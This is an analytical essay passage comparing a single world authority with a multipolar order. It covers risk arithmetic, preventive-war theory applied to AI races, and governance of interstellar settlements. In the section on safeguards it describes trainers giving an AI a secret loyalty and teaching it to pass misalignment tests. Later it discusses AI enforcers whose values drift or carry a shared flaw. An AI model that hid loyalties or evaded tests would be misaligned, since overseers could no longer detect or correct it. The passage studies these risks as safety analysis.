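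Dividing power between a legislature, courts and an executive does not help much if only the executive has troops. In 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep black pupils out of a school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. The court prevailed because President Eisenhower sent soldiers. If the president had defied the court instead, it would have had no troops to enforce its order.

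The guards could be divided too. Dictators often keep several rival security forces, but this protects the dictator, who commands them all. To protect everyone else, different branches would have to command different forces, perhaps three of equal strength, so that any two could defeat the third. That brings back the multipolar problem, because the forces might race to outgrow one another, two might conspire, or a deadlock might become a civil war. If each of the three pairs had an independent 0.1% yearly chance of conspiring successfully, the risk of a successful conspiracy would be about 0.3% a year.

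Internal rivalry should still be easier to manage than rivalry between great powers. The founders could limit the size of each force before any had a lead, let each inspect the others from the start, and put all of them under the same law. The American states Deudney describes had some of these advantages and kept the peace for 72 years before the Civil War. But if no one commands all the guards, the order is a singleton only on the middle reading, and a singleton on the narrow reading is the hardest kind to make safe.

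Internal diversity would restore some of the missing pressure to correct mistakes. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within it. People could then move between them and copy what worked, and a region that still taught genetics could have exposed the errors of a Lysenko elsewhere. This is a good remedy for honest mistakes and slow decay, but it offers little protection against a tyrant, because the regions could differ only as long as the centre allowed it.

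The most promising safeguard is to bind AI guards to a constitution. Replacing soldiers with AI removes a check on rulers, the risk that their soldiers will defect. But such guards could strengthen that check by refusing illegal orders more reliably than soldiers have. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers make AI systems refuse to help with coups.

Power would move to whoever trained the guards. Davidson warns that the people who shape a model's values could add an unreported stage of training to give it a secret loyalty. If they could also read the code of the team that tests for misalignment, they could teach the model to pass the tests. He therefore wants companies to keep these teams apart. A world authority could go further by having several countries train separate guards and test one another's. That would help only if researchers had learned to detect hidden goals.

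Incorruptible guards would also enforce any mistake in the constitution, so people need a way to amend it. A tyrant could use the same process. In March 1933, the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws without parliament's consent. The vote met the constitution's requirement of a two-thirds majority, but stormtroopers stood in the chamber and the police had arrested many of the Communist deputies. The act was due to expire after four years, but by then Hitler controlled the parliament, which renewed it.

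AI guards could refuse to recognize a vote held under such threats, if their makers had foreseen this tactic. Rules could also require two votes ten years apart, which would force a tyrant to keep control for longer but would delay urgent corrections just as much. No voting rule protects perfectly against both capture and error. A constitution that only polices AI is less exposed to error because it covers fewer subjects.

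Davidson reaches a similar conclusion in comparing national AI projects. He thinks a carefully designed central project could carry less risk of a coup than the present situation, in which very little constrains the companies. But he expects the risk to be lower still with several projects under transparency and safety rules.

### When the singleton becomes the safer choice

How good these safeguards have to be depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Suppose, with invented figures, that forming a singleton carries a one-off 20% risk of permanent tyranny and no risk after that, while a multipolar order has a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year. The singleton's chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 80%. The multipolar order's chance over *n* years is 0.998ⁿ, which falls below 80% after 112 years, so the singleton is the safer choice only over periods at least that long.

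In general, let *T* be the one-off risk of forming the singleton, *s* its yearly risk afterwards, and *m* the yearly risk in a multipolar order. If *m* is greater than *s*, the two are equally safe at

*n* = ln(1 − *T*) / [ln(1 − *m*) − ln(1 − *s*)].

With *s* at zero, the singleton becomes the safer choice after the following number of years.

| One-off risk of tyranny | Multipolar risk of 0.1% a year | 0.2% a year | 1% a year |
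|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52 | 26 | 6 |
| 20% | 224 | 112 | 23 |
| 50% | 693 | 347 | 69 |

A singleton would very likely carry some yearly risk from decay, coups and mistakes. With the original figures of 20% and 0.2%, a yearly risk of 0.05% for the singleton raises the break-even point from 112 years to 149, a risk of 0.1% raises it to 223, and 0.15% raises it to 446. At 0.2% or more, the singleton never becomes the safer choice. Over long periods, safeguards that keep the authority sound each year therefore matter more than founding it without flaws.

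The multipolar order's risk need not stay constant either. If it starts at 0.2% a year and drops by half at the end of every 50 years, the total risk over all future time is about 18%, so a singleton with a one-off risk of 20% is never safer. If it drops by half only at the end of every century, the total is about 33%, and the singleton has the lower cumulative risk after about 123 years. A fairly small disagreement about how fast defences and agreements will improve can therefore change which arrangement is safer.

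Caplan's estimates can go into the same comparison, though he did not use them this way. His estimates are 25% for a world with one country and 0.1% for a world that keeps all its countries. If tyranny and other catastrophes are equally bad, a world government that removed every other danger would be the safer choice over a thousand years whenever those dangers exceeded about 0.03% a year. If it only halved them, the threshold would be about 0.06%. So even someone as worried about world government as Caplan could favour one if they thought the other dangers were large enough and that a world government would reduce them.

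But tyranny and extinction may not be equally bad. People under a tyranny are still alive, and their descendants might one day be free. On the other hand, a regime that inflicted terrible suffering for millions of years could be worse than extinction. Suppose the original singleton risks only tyranny and the multipolar order risks only extinction. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction should prefer the singleton after 53 years instead of 112. If they think tyranny is twice as bad, they should prefer the singleton only after 256 years. If they think it is five times as bad, they should never prefer the singleton, because a 20% chance of tyranny would then be as bad as certain extinction.

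That last result changes if the multipolar order can also end in tyranny, as Davidson's work suggests. If permanent tyranny makes up half of the multipolar order's 0.2% yearly risk, even someone who thinks tyranny is five times as bad as extinction should prefer the singleton after about 203 years. Hatred of tyranny is therefore a strong reason to oppose a singleton only for people who think several powers can prevent it.

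People could also postpone the choice. Suppose 30 more years of research would cut the founding risk from 20% to 10%. The multipolar risk during those years would be about 6%, so the total risk would be about 15% instead of 20%. With these figures, waiting is worthwhile if the research takes less than about 59 years and people can still form a singleton at the end.

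## Can a single authority be reached without war or coercion?

The break-even figures for a singleton include only the risk that it becomes a tyranny, but forming one might also start a war. If a singleton carried a 20% risk of tyranny and forming it carried a further 20% risk of catastrophic war, it would take 223 years instead of 112 to become safer than a multipolar order with a 0.2% yearly risk.

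A single world authority could form in at least four ways. States might agree to one after a disaster, a leading coalition might set terms that the others accept, one AI project might get too far ahead for anyone to resist, or one power might conquer the rest. Only conquest has to involve war. But each route would leave some powers unable to defend themselves, and a state that expects this has a reason to fight before it happens.

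### The commitment problem

States, like rival AIs, may fight over something they would both rather split if they can't trust each other to keep a deal. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) traces preventive war to this kind of commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war and would lose 15 by fighting, whether or not it won, so each expects 50 − 15 = 35 from war. If their odds were not going to change, they could split the prize and get 50 each. But suppose the first state's chance of winning will soon fall to 10%. Its rival could then expect 90 − 15 = 75 from a war and would have no reason to accept less. The best bargain the first state can count on later is 25, so it fights now for an expected 35. The rival would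 promise it more to avoid the war, but nobody could make the rival keep that promise once it was stronger.

In this example, the declining state should fight if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of the prize, exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. The fall is worth 40 and the costs are 30, so it should fight. Powell (2006) showed that Fearon's different commitment problems are closely related, because a large, rapid shift in power can produce all of them.

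A singleton would be the most extreme shift in power. The first state can count on 25 only because its rival still has a 10% chance of defeat and would still lose 15 by fighting. A rival with a decisive strategic advantage would face neither that risk nor that loss, so the first state would get only what the rival chose to give it.

| Chance of winning later | Rival's cost of war later | Best bargain to count on later | Better to fight now for 35? |
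|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 45 | No |
| 20% | 15 | 35 | No difference |
| 10% | 15 | 25 | Yes |
| 10% | 60 | 70 | No |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The fourth row, where the cost of war is very high, may help explain why the Soviet Union declined and broke up in 1991 without attacking the West. Even after it weakened, its nuclear weapons would have made a war ruinous for its rivals, so its leaders could expect a tolerable peace. If an AI had been able to disable those weapons, its leaders could no longer have expected that.

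The post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. Its author thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage, after which no other country could punish it for breaking a treaty. Other countries might be happy with a guaranteed share of the resulting wealth, but they could not enforce the guarantee.

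### The nuclear monopoly and attacks on nuclear programmes

Leaders have often worried about future shifts in power. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon himself thinks Germany's fear of Russia's growing army made it more willing to risk war in 1914 but did not cause the war by itself.

The American atomic monopoly is a better test, because the United States had a temporary lead and some prominent people wanted to use that lead. Between 1945 and 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it joined an international authority. He expected the Soviet government to give in. He later denied having supported such a threat, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the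 bomb, favoured a preventive attack. According to his obituary in *Life* magazine, he said that if others proposed bombing the Soviet Union tomorrow, he would ask why not today.

The US government never issued such an ultimatum. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. In May 1949, a committee of American officers estimated that atomic attacks on 70 cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by themselves make the country surrender. Officials had also expected their atomic monopoly to last longer than it did, so they felt less pressure to act. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war in September 1950, a week after his navy secretary had called for one.

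So a state can see its lead disappearing and still not attack. But American leaders expected a Soviet bomb to end their advantage, not to make the Soviet Union ruler of the world. They had less to lose by waiting than a government that expects its rival to form a singleton.

States have sometimes attacked weaker countries' nuclear programmes. Israel, for example, bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Iraq put much more effort into a secret weapons programme. The United States considered attacking China's programme in 1963 and 1964 but let China test a bomb. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied such cases from 1941 to 2000. They found that states were more likely to attack, or seriously consider attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons when the two countries had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic, and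 when their foreign policies diverged.

These cases suggest that a state may use force against a feared technology if it can tolerate the consequences. They are weaker evidence about attacks between the United States and China, which could respond with nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that either would start such a war while superintelligence is only a theoretical possibility, since leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. But they think a government might take the risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A race could also make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, where factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips.

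### Removing the reason to fight

Two states could prevent the shift in power by building superintelligence together, with neither able to use it without the other's consent. Neither would then have to rely on the other's promise. In the numerical example, the rising state would gain too, because it could give its rival a secure share of 40 and keep 60, whereas it expects 35 from an immediate war.

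Fearon notes that rising states have sometimes given up part of their gains for this reason. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too. This could harm weaker states, as in 1772, when Russia, Prussia and Austria preserved the balance among themselves by taking land from Poland. Similarly, a joint American and Chinese project might reassure those two countries but alarm Russia, which has enough nuclear weapons to make its objections matter. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it would stop everyone from building superintelligence, including the two countries that run the agreement.

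Binding guarantees would let one state lead without threatening the rest. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests building AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others, and using AI to detect whether leaders are lying about their intentions. The first idea is more promising because the AI could restrain the country even if its leaders changed their minds, though rivals would need to inspect it and make sure that nobody could retrain it later. Lie detection would help less, because Fearon's commitment problem arises even when states understand each other's motives perfectly. A president might sincerely promise to share power, and a successor who no longer feared anyone might break that promise.

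The same author points out that greater openness could also backfire, because a state that learned how far ahead its rival was might become more willing to attack.

Slower progress helps by giving the rising state time to compensate its rival. Suppose the disputed prize yields 10 a year and both states value next year's yield at 90% of this year's, so holding the prize forever is worth 100. The rising state can offer at most 10 this year. In Fearon's full model, with war still costing the declining state 15, that offer prevents war only if the declining state's chance of winning, initially 50%, falls by no more than about 7 percentage points in the first year. With large enough concessions each year, its chance could fall to 10% over five years without a war, but not in a single year.

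Before the US–China talks in September, the Center for American Progress (2026) urged both governments to discuss how to "moderate the speed" of AI development. Any agreement to slow down would need verification, because a state that secretly kept up its pace would bring back the sudden shift.

### Consent after a shock

Bostrom suggests that support for a singleton could grow gradually as coordination problems became more obvious, and that a catastrophe could speed this up. The world wars led to new institutions, but the great powers agreed only to bodies that could not overrule them. The US Senate kept the United States out of the League of Nations, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a veto. The Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, failed even though it was proposed after Hiroshima.

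Europe went further after 1945, when countries that had fought one another for centuries gradually created common laws and courts. But they kept their own armies, and Britain was able to leave the European Union in 2020. Many political unions have formed partly because their members feared an outside enemy. A world authority would have no foreign enemy to unite its members, though a dangerous AI might have the same effect.

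An AI disaster would have to scare governments into accepting a single authority, yet be mild and early enough for them to survive and respond. In 2026, alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model led to talks and an incident channel between two countries, far short of an authority that could restrain either. A bigger shock might achieve more, but it could also lead governments to blame each other, especially if one country's AI had harmed another country.

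Even willing states would face the commitment problem when handing over their weapons, because whoever gained control of the new authority could rewrite the terms. The last steps towards a monopoly of force would therefore be the most dangerous. States could more easily agree to an authority on the middle reading, because they could keep enough force to resist if someone captured it.

### A coalition that sets the terms

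Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a more forceful route in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced AI, develop it quickly, and limit its rivals' access to chips. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported its strategy. He hoped that even its main adversaries would eventually accept the offer instead of competing. The optimistic result would be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democracies' position after the Cold War.

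The plan is attractive in that countries could join without being conquered. But overwhelming force would back the offer, so their consent would not be entirely free. The coalition would also have to get through the years before its superiority was secure. If China were the declining state in the numerical example, it would need a guaranteed share worth at least 35, but a coalition that no longer feared China could reduce that share at will. Rendall and colleagues warn that the prospect of one state taking over the world could set off an intense security dilemma, in which steps one country takes to protect itself make others feel less safe.

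Supporters of a democratic lead can reply that refusing to compete doesn't stop an autocracy from winning. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should preserve their large advantage in compute. This argument is serious if China is close behind and determined to win, but Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. They worry that talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

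Amodei has since put more emphasis on the dangers of the leading side's own power. The Decoder reported that in January 2026 he still wanted to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", but also said democracies should not use it in ways that made them more like their adversaries. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him naming AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

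That June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the most powerful AI might come to resemble nuclear weapons material and need stricter regulation than he was then proposing. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he still described international cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that used supply chains and export controls against autocracies. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for companies to coordinate the pace of AI progress and for global cooperation. A slower pace would make the commitment problem easier to manage, but only if the democracies had to slow down as well as their rivals.

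### One project's decisive lead

A single project might try to avoid negotiation. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "pivotal act", an action that would stop anyone else from building an AI that destroyed the world. His usual example is an AI that disables the world's most powerful AI chips, though he offers it as a placeholder, not a plan. The approach is attractive because the developers would only need to align their AI well enough for one limited task, instead of giving it values fit to govern the world.

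But one act might not be enough, because people could rebuild the chips. The project would have to remain able to stop them, which would make it close to a singleton on the narrow reading, even if its founders didn't want to rule.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected that planning a pivotal act could provoke conflict. If other laboratories and governments suspected that one laboratory intended to shut down everyone else's AI, they would feel threatened, be less willing to share safety research with it, and be more likely to race or interfere. Critch also argued that a good outcome doesn't have to come from one group acting alone. For example, an AI that demonstrated the danger could help persuade governments to regulate AI hardware.

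Yudkowsky's defenders doubt that governments would respond in time even to clear evidence, since governments did not ban risky virus research after Covid. That is a good reason not to rely on persuasion, but it isn't a rebuttal of Critch's point about provocation, because a government too slow to regulate might still be quick to attack a foreign threat. By 2025, Yudkowsky himself was campaigning for an international treaty.

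A national project would face a similar problem. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead over China, then use part of that lead to make AI safe and negotiate from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan assumes China would not start a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm it without unacceptable losses.

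*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If both are true, the losing side has a strong reason to attack. An AI that could defeat every army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and whoever commanded it could seize power at home.

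One argument is that a country racing to build powerful AI could avoid a serious risk of war in three ways, each with a problem. If its rivals didn't realize what was at stake, it would have no need to race them. It could try to keep the project secret, but data centres, energy use and the movements of researchers would be hard to hide. If its rivals believed they could still win, the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. Spying creates a similar problem. The country would lose its lead if rivals could steal the project's results, but they would have more reason to attack if they couldn't.

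Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice for a state that thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. But if winning alone were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be better whatever the rival did. So their conclusion holds only if governments believe that even the winner would be in great danger, which a president who trusts the country's engineers and generals may not believe.

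Another of their examples shows how verification could help. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, and care only about survival, they will build it. If verification reduced the chance of China building it to below 10%, they would decide not to, even if they cared no more about the rest of humanity.

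### When stopping a singleton is more dangerous

Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky, but adds that trying to prevent one could sometimes be too. States may therefore not have good reason to resist every attempt to form one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a project about to gain control of the world has a 20% chance of becoming a tyranny. Attacking it has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophic war and, if no such war follows, a 50% chance of stopping the project. The total risk from attacking is then 37%, compared with 20% from not attacking, even if a world without a singleton would be perfectly safe. With these figures, attacking is safer only if the project's chance of becoming a tyranny is above about 46%. Rivals might easily overestimate that chance, since they would know little about the project and would have their own power to protect.

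Blocking an authority that states could create by agreement might also be a mistake. Bostrom points out that a singleton formed before anyone had a decisive technological advantage could share the benefits more fairly than one formed by the winner of a race. If governments reject every shared authority because it might become too powerful, and one of them later gains such an advantage, the others will have no say in the terms it imposes.

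## What distance and the speed of light do to every arrangement

A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton, in Bostrom's sense, if independent space colonies or an alien civilization were within reach. He adds that the universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another. Settlements around neighbouring stars would fall between these cases, because they might be able to harm one another even though governing across that distance would be very hard.

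### How far an order can carry

Inside the solar system, light-speed delays are only a minor problem for a government. A message to Mars and its reply take between 6 and 45 minutes, and an exchange with Neptune takes about 8 hours. MIRI's draft treaty gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, and a settlement four times as far away as Neptune could still meet that deadline. The delays are far longer between stars.

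| Distance | Message and reply | From a violation to the arrival of a fleet at half the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest star (4.25 light-years) | 8.5 years | 13 years |
| 100 light-years | 200 years | 300 years |
| Across the Galaxy (100,000 light-years) | 200,000 years | 300,000 years |
| Andromeda galaxy (2.5 million light-years) | 5 million years | 7.5 million years |

A government can rule a distant territory even when messages are slow. Spain governed the Philippines for three centuries, although a letter and its reply could take more than a year. But the governor relied on Spain for money and soldiers, whereas a settlement around another star would have to produce nearly everything itself.

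Suppose a settlement at the nearest star started a secret AI project with a breakout time of a year. Earth would learn of it more than four years later, and a signal to switch off the settlement's chips would take just as long to arrive. Buterin's chips, which stop working without fresh permission each week, would not shorten the delay, because permissions Earth sent before learning of the violation would keep arriving for 8.5 years after the project began. Inspectors living at the settlement could notice in time, but they would have to act without consulting Earth.

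Deterrence weakens too, because punishment arrives late. In the earlier example, two states each gain 60 a year if both comply. A cheater gets 100 a year until the other side responds, and 20 a year after that. If the response takes *n* years, and each state values next year at *w* times this year, complying is at least as good as cheating only if *wⁿ* is at least one half. With *w* at 0.9, the response can take at most 6.6 years. A response between even neighbouring stars would take longer, so an agreement that was stable on Earth would fail there. It would hold only if both sides valued next year at 92% of this year or more. Across the Galaxy, they would have to discount the future by less than 0.0004% a year. No human government is that patient, though a machine that expected to last for billions of years might be.

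Agreements would also be hard to fix. Ten rounds of negotiation with a settlement at the nearest star would take 85 years. If AI training methods still improved threefold each year, a limit on compute would be out of date by a factor of about 11,000 by the time a proposal to change it got an answer. Technology may be improving more slowly by the time people reach other stars, in which case old rules would last longer.

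### Whether the settlements would fight

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that space settlement would probably lead to disaster. As *The real issues with colonizing space* (2019) summarizes the argument, settlers would diversify into different species, which might come to distrust and eventually try to destroy one another. Even peaceful settlers might strike first out of fear, because they would have no common authority to protect them. Torres concluded that people should delay settlement as long as possible.

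Daniel Deudney, the theorist of mutual restraints, also wants to postpone settlement. His 2020 book *Dark Skies* is mostly about the solar system, where a colony that could steer an asteroid away from a planet could also steer one towards it. But early colonies would depend on Earth for many vital supplies, as *The real issues with colonizing space* points out, and would not survive long without it. That dependence would make them poor backups for humanity, but it would also give Earth a great deal of influence over them.

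In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković replied that Torres's picture of settlers in constant fear of one another was largely flawed. He agreed that anyone planning humanity's future in space should consider the risk of vast suffering. But he saw a real danger that taking the sceptics too seriously would delay or prevent a flourishing future.

Distance may also leave settlers with little to fight about. *Space settlement and the time of perils* compares them to Bolivia and Bhutan, which don't fight each other because they presumably have very little contact. It also mentions a theory that barriers such as the Amazon have helped limit wars in South America by depriving states of reasons to fight. This argument is a good answer to worries about wars over trade and territory, but a weaker answer to Torres, in whose scenario settlers attack because they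 fear what a distant neighbour might do.

They would also need weapons that worked over such distances. The podcast host Rob Wiblin presents an analysis by Beren Millidge of a war between two civilizations that each control a whole galaxy and have run out of useful things to invent. Three weapons are possible:

- **Lasers** give no warning, but one fired from Andromeda at our galaxy would rely on information that was 5 million years old when the beam arrived. It could hit planets and stars, which move predictably, but not habitats that kept changing course.
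- **Projectiles** close to the speed of light could steer towards a moving target. But defenders might have 250,000 years of warning, and would only have to nudge each one off course.
- **Invasion fleets** would have to slow down, which would make them visible for thousands of years.

Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender would have a strong advantage and that the universe would probably become a stable patchwork in which each galaxy belonged to whoever settled it first. An attacker that valued destruction for its own sake might still attack, even if it lost more than it gained.

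Between neighbouring stars, the defender's advantage is smaller. When a laser beam arrived, its targeting information would be 8.5 years out of date instead of 5 million. A projectile from the nearest star would give less than six months of warning at 90% of the speed of light, and about 16 days at 99%. A habitat could still dodge the laser, because changing its speed by one metre per second would put it about 270,000 kilometres from its expected position after 8.5 years. A planet can't do that, and Wiblin considers humanity extremely vulnerable for as long as it stays on a few predictable objects. The most dangerous period could therefore be the early years of settlement, when colonies are strong enough to defy Earth but most people still live on planets.

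### When one settlement can destroy all the others

Even perfect defences against attack would not help if a disaster that started in one place could spread everywhere. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) lists several disasters that might spread this way. Self-replicating machines, once released, could hunt down every civilization they found, and so could a hostile superintelligence. An experiment could also trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and tear all matter apart.

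Whether more settlements make humanity safer depends on which kind of disaster is more likely. If disasters stay local, settlements are like Eubanks's drives, and each new one makes losing them all less likely. But if any settlement can destroy all the others, the danger grows with their number, as it does with laboratories. If 1,000 settlements each have a 0.1% chance per century of destroying the rest, the chance of getting through one century is about 37%.

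Both kinds of risk may exist together. Suppose each settlement has a 10% chance per century of destroying only itself and a 0.01% chance of destroying everyone.

| Settlements | Risk of losing all to separate local disasters | Risk of one disaster that destroys all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.02% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
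| 1,000 | Almost zero | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | Almost zero | 99.995% | 99.995% |

With these invented figures, four settlements are safest, and 1,000 are about as dangerous as one. For 100 million settlements to keep the total risk at 1% per century, each could have only about a 1-in-10-billion chance of causing a universal disaster.

The argument depends on whether such disasters are possible. Stone guesses there is a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible. He is certain that self-replicating machines are possible, and gives a 75% chance that they could destroy a galactic civilization. He has since said that his overall estimate of the chance that any such danger is real and could destroy a galactic civilization ranges from 20% to 70%.

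A reader who commented on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* objected that most of the disasters it lists either can be defended against, as hostile machines can, or depend on doubtful physics. Stone anticipates the first point, arguing that a probe able to study a settlement's defences and redesign itself could defeat them. But defenders could study the probe too, and would have a whole star's resources, so his argument works best if the probes first multiply somewhere uninhabited.

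Another reader suggested that some settlers could escape any disaster by travelling away from the rest at close to the speed of light. A disaster that spread at the speed of light would eventually catch them if they relied on speed alone. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away so fast that light from here will never reach them. Settlers who got far enough would be safe from everyone they left behind, although a disaster could still destroy most of what humanity had built.

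### How fast expansion could go

Competition might also make settlers wasteful. In a 1998 paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Robin Hanson modelled a race between colonists. Suppose each journey covers 10 light-years at half the speed of light and takes 20 years. Colonists who use up a star system's resources to launch new ships after 100 years advance 10 light-years every 120 years. Colonists who build a lasting society and launch after 1,000 years take 1,020 years to go as far. The hasty colonists spread 8.5 times as fast, so they soon occupy the whole frontier and leave exhausted systems behind. Bostrom lists preventing such a race among the advantages of a singleton.

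The race might be different if nobody had to stop along the way. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilization could launch machines directly from the solar system towards every galaxy it could ever reach. Robots would first take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors, whose power would speed up the digging. Starting with one square kilometre of solar panels, this would take 31 years, and most of the planet would be dismantled in the last four.

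The collectors would then power the launches. In one version, each probe carries a 30-gram self-replicating machine and a fusion rocket to slow the probe down. At 80% of the speed of light, such probes could reach about 760 million galaxies, and launching two at each would take six hours of the Sun's energy output. On arrival, the machines would build their own collectors and send probes to nearly every star in their galaxy.

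Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram machine that can do this. Armstrong and Sandberg treat 500 tonnes as a cautious upper limit for the payload. Launches with that payload would need the Sun's entire energy output for more than 11,000 years, which is still a very short time compared with the age of the Galaxy.

Hanson's frontier race matters less if probes can go straight to their destinations, because settlers then gain little by using up one star's resources to reach the next. They would compete to launch first instead, since whoever did could claim almost everything. If Wiblin is right that established defenders are nearly impossible to dislodge, latecomers would have almost no chance of taking it from them.

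### Enforcers sent ahead

If one settlement could destroy all the others and Earth could not stop it in time, an enforcer would have to be present at every star. Stone suggests that a governance system would have to spread ahead of human settlers, or at least with them. It would have to be impossible to overthrow, manipulate or avoid, and it would have to deal with any alien civilizations it met. It would also have to know every route to a galaxy-wide disaster, observe any activity that might lead to one, and be able to stop that activity. He says a system that knows, sees and can prevent everything relevant is basically God, so people might need a superintelligence to do the job.

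One version would send tamper-resistant AI enforcers to every star before anyone settled there, and the enforcers would have to stay identical in every way that mattered. Suppose each copying step had a 0.01% chance of introducing an unnoticed harmful change. If the machines spread across the Galaxy in 10,000 short hops, copying themselves at each one, the last copy in a line would have a 63% chance of having inherited or acquired such a change. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that direct launches would reach nearly every star within two or three generations of machines, which would cut the chance to about 0.03%. But the Galaxy has about 250 billion stars, so even that rate would mean some 75 million faulty enforcers.

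Error correction could deal with most accidental changes. Each new machine could compare a fingerprint of its software with the original's fingerprint and stay off if they differed. A 256-bit fingerprint would miss only about one random change in 10⁷⁷. The checking equipment could fail too, but designers could include several independent checks.

Fingerprints would not stop the enforcers' behaviour from drifting once they were running. An enforcer that learned from experience might come to interpret its goals differently from its neighbours, even if nobody altered its original software, while one that could not learn might miss a danger its designers had never imagined. Copies could also share a flaw from the beginning. Comparing them would not reveal it, and if it made them tyrannical, people would have nowhere to escape to.

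Letting Earth correct the enforcers by sending new instructions would be risky, because whoever captured the transmitter could gradually take over the Galaxy. But if the enforcers refused all instructions, their designers' mistakes would be permanent. They could require many star systems to approve a change, but collecting votes from across the Galaxy would take about 100,000 years.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broad enough to count scattered enforcers as one agency if they share the same values. They could follow the same rule without communicating, just as two copies of a calculator give the same answer. If each could defeat any threat in its own star system, together they could keep control of the whole Galaxy. This singleton would have no central seat of government, though each star system would also have something very close to a singleton of its own.

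Copies of an enforcer would act as one only in situations that their shared rules prepared them for. If one copy discovered that vacuum decay required much less energy than anyone had thought, its warning could take 100,000 years to reach the farthest copies. In the meantime, people near those copies might make the same discovery and use it. The copies would have to leave a large margin of safety when forbidding dangerous experiments, without knowing how large it needed to be.

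Stone admits that the idea sounds authoritarian. He mentions a less intrusive alternative, in which people expand only within virtual worlds and send machines out to gather resources. With no independent people at other stars, fewer actors could cause a disaster, but the machines would still have to be reliable.

### What has to be settled before the first launch

A guest in an 80,000 Hours interview said that all humans still live on one planet or just above it, but will eventually be too spread out to coordinate. The guest suggested that people might want to decide beforehand some things that should hold for all their descendants.

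The deadline may come after the first interstellar mission leaves. Stone expects early ships to be slow enough for later ones to catch up. A ship at 5% of the speed of light would take 85 years to reach the nearest star. One at 50% could leave 76 years later and still arrive first, perhaps carrying an enforcer or an offer to join a common system. The first settlers would also probably need a long time before they could send their own ships. But the settlers might refuse the offer, and if defence is easier than attack, nobody could easily force them to accept.

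Fast self-replicating probes would be much harder to recall or redirect after launch. If people launched a probe at 99% of the speed of light and changed their minds a century later, their message would not reach it until 10,000 years after launch. By then it might already have stopped, copied itself and sent out more probes. Any rules for such machines would have to be in place before they left.

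A treaty could forbid these launches without creating enforcers for the whole Galaxy. Governments would easily notice a rival dismantling Mercury, but a single probe might be much harder to detect. Armstrong and Sandberg's smallest probe able to stop at its destination weighs 5 kilograms, and launching it at 99% of the speed of light would take about three days of the world's current energy use, not counting its antimatter fuel. No one can build such a probe today, but if it became possible, one successful violation could be enough to defeat the treaty, because the probe could build everything else it needed.

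The powers on Earth would also have to trust one another not to claim the stars for themselves. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* notes that a country far behind economically could overtake the leader by being the first to build a swarm of solar collectors in space. In a comment, Stone doubts that nuclear deterrence would give a country left behind much influence in space, because its leaders could not convincingly threaten a war that would destroy their own country for the sake of half the Galaxy. If he is right, one state could decide who gets the stars even while Earth remained multipolar.

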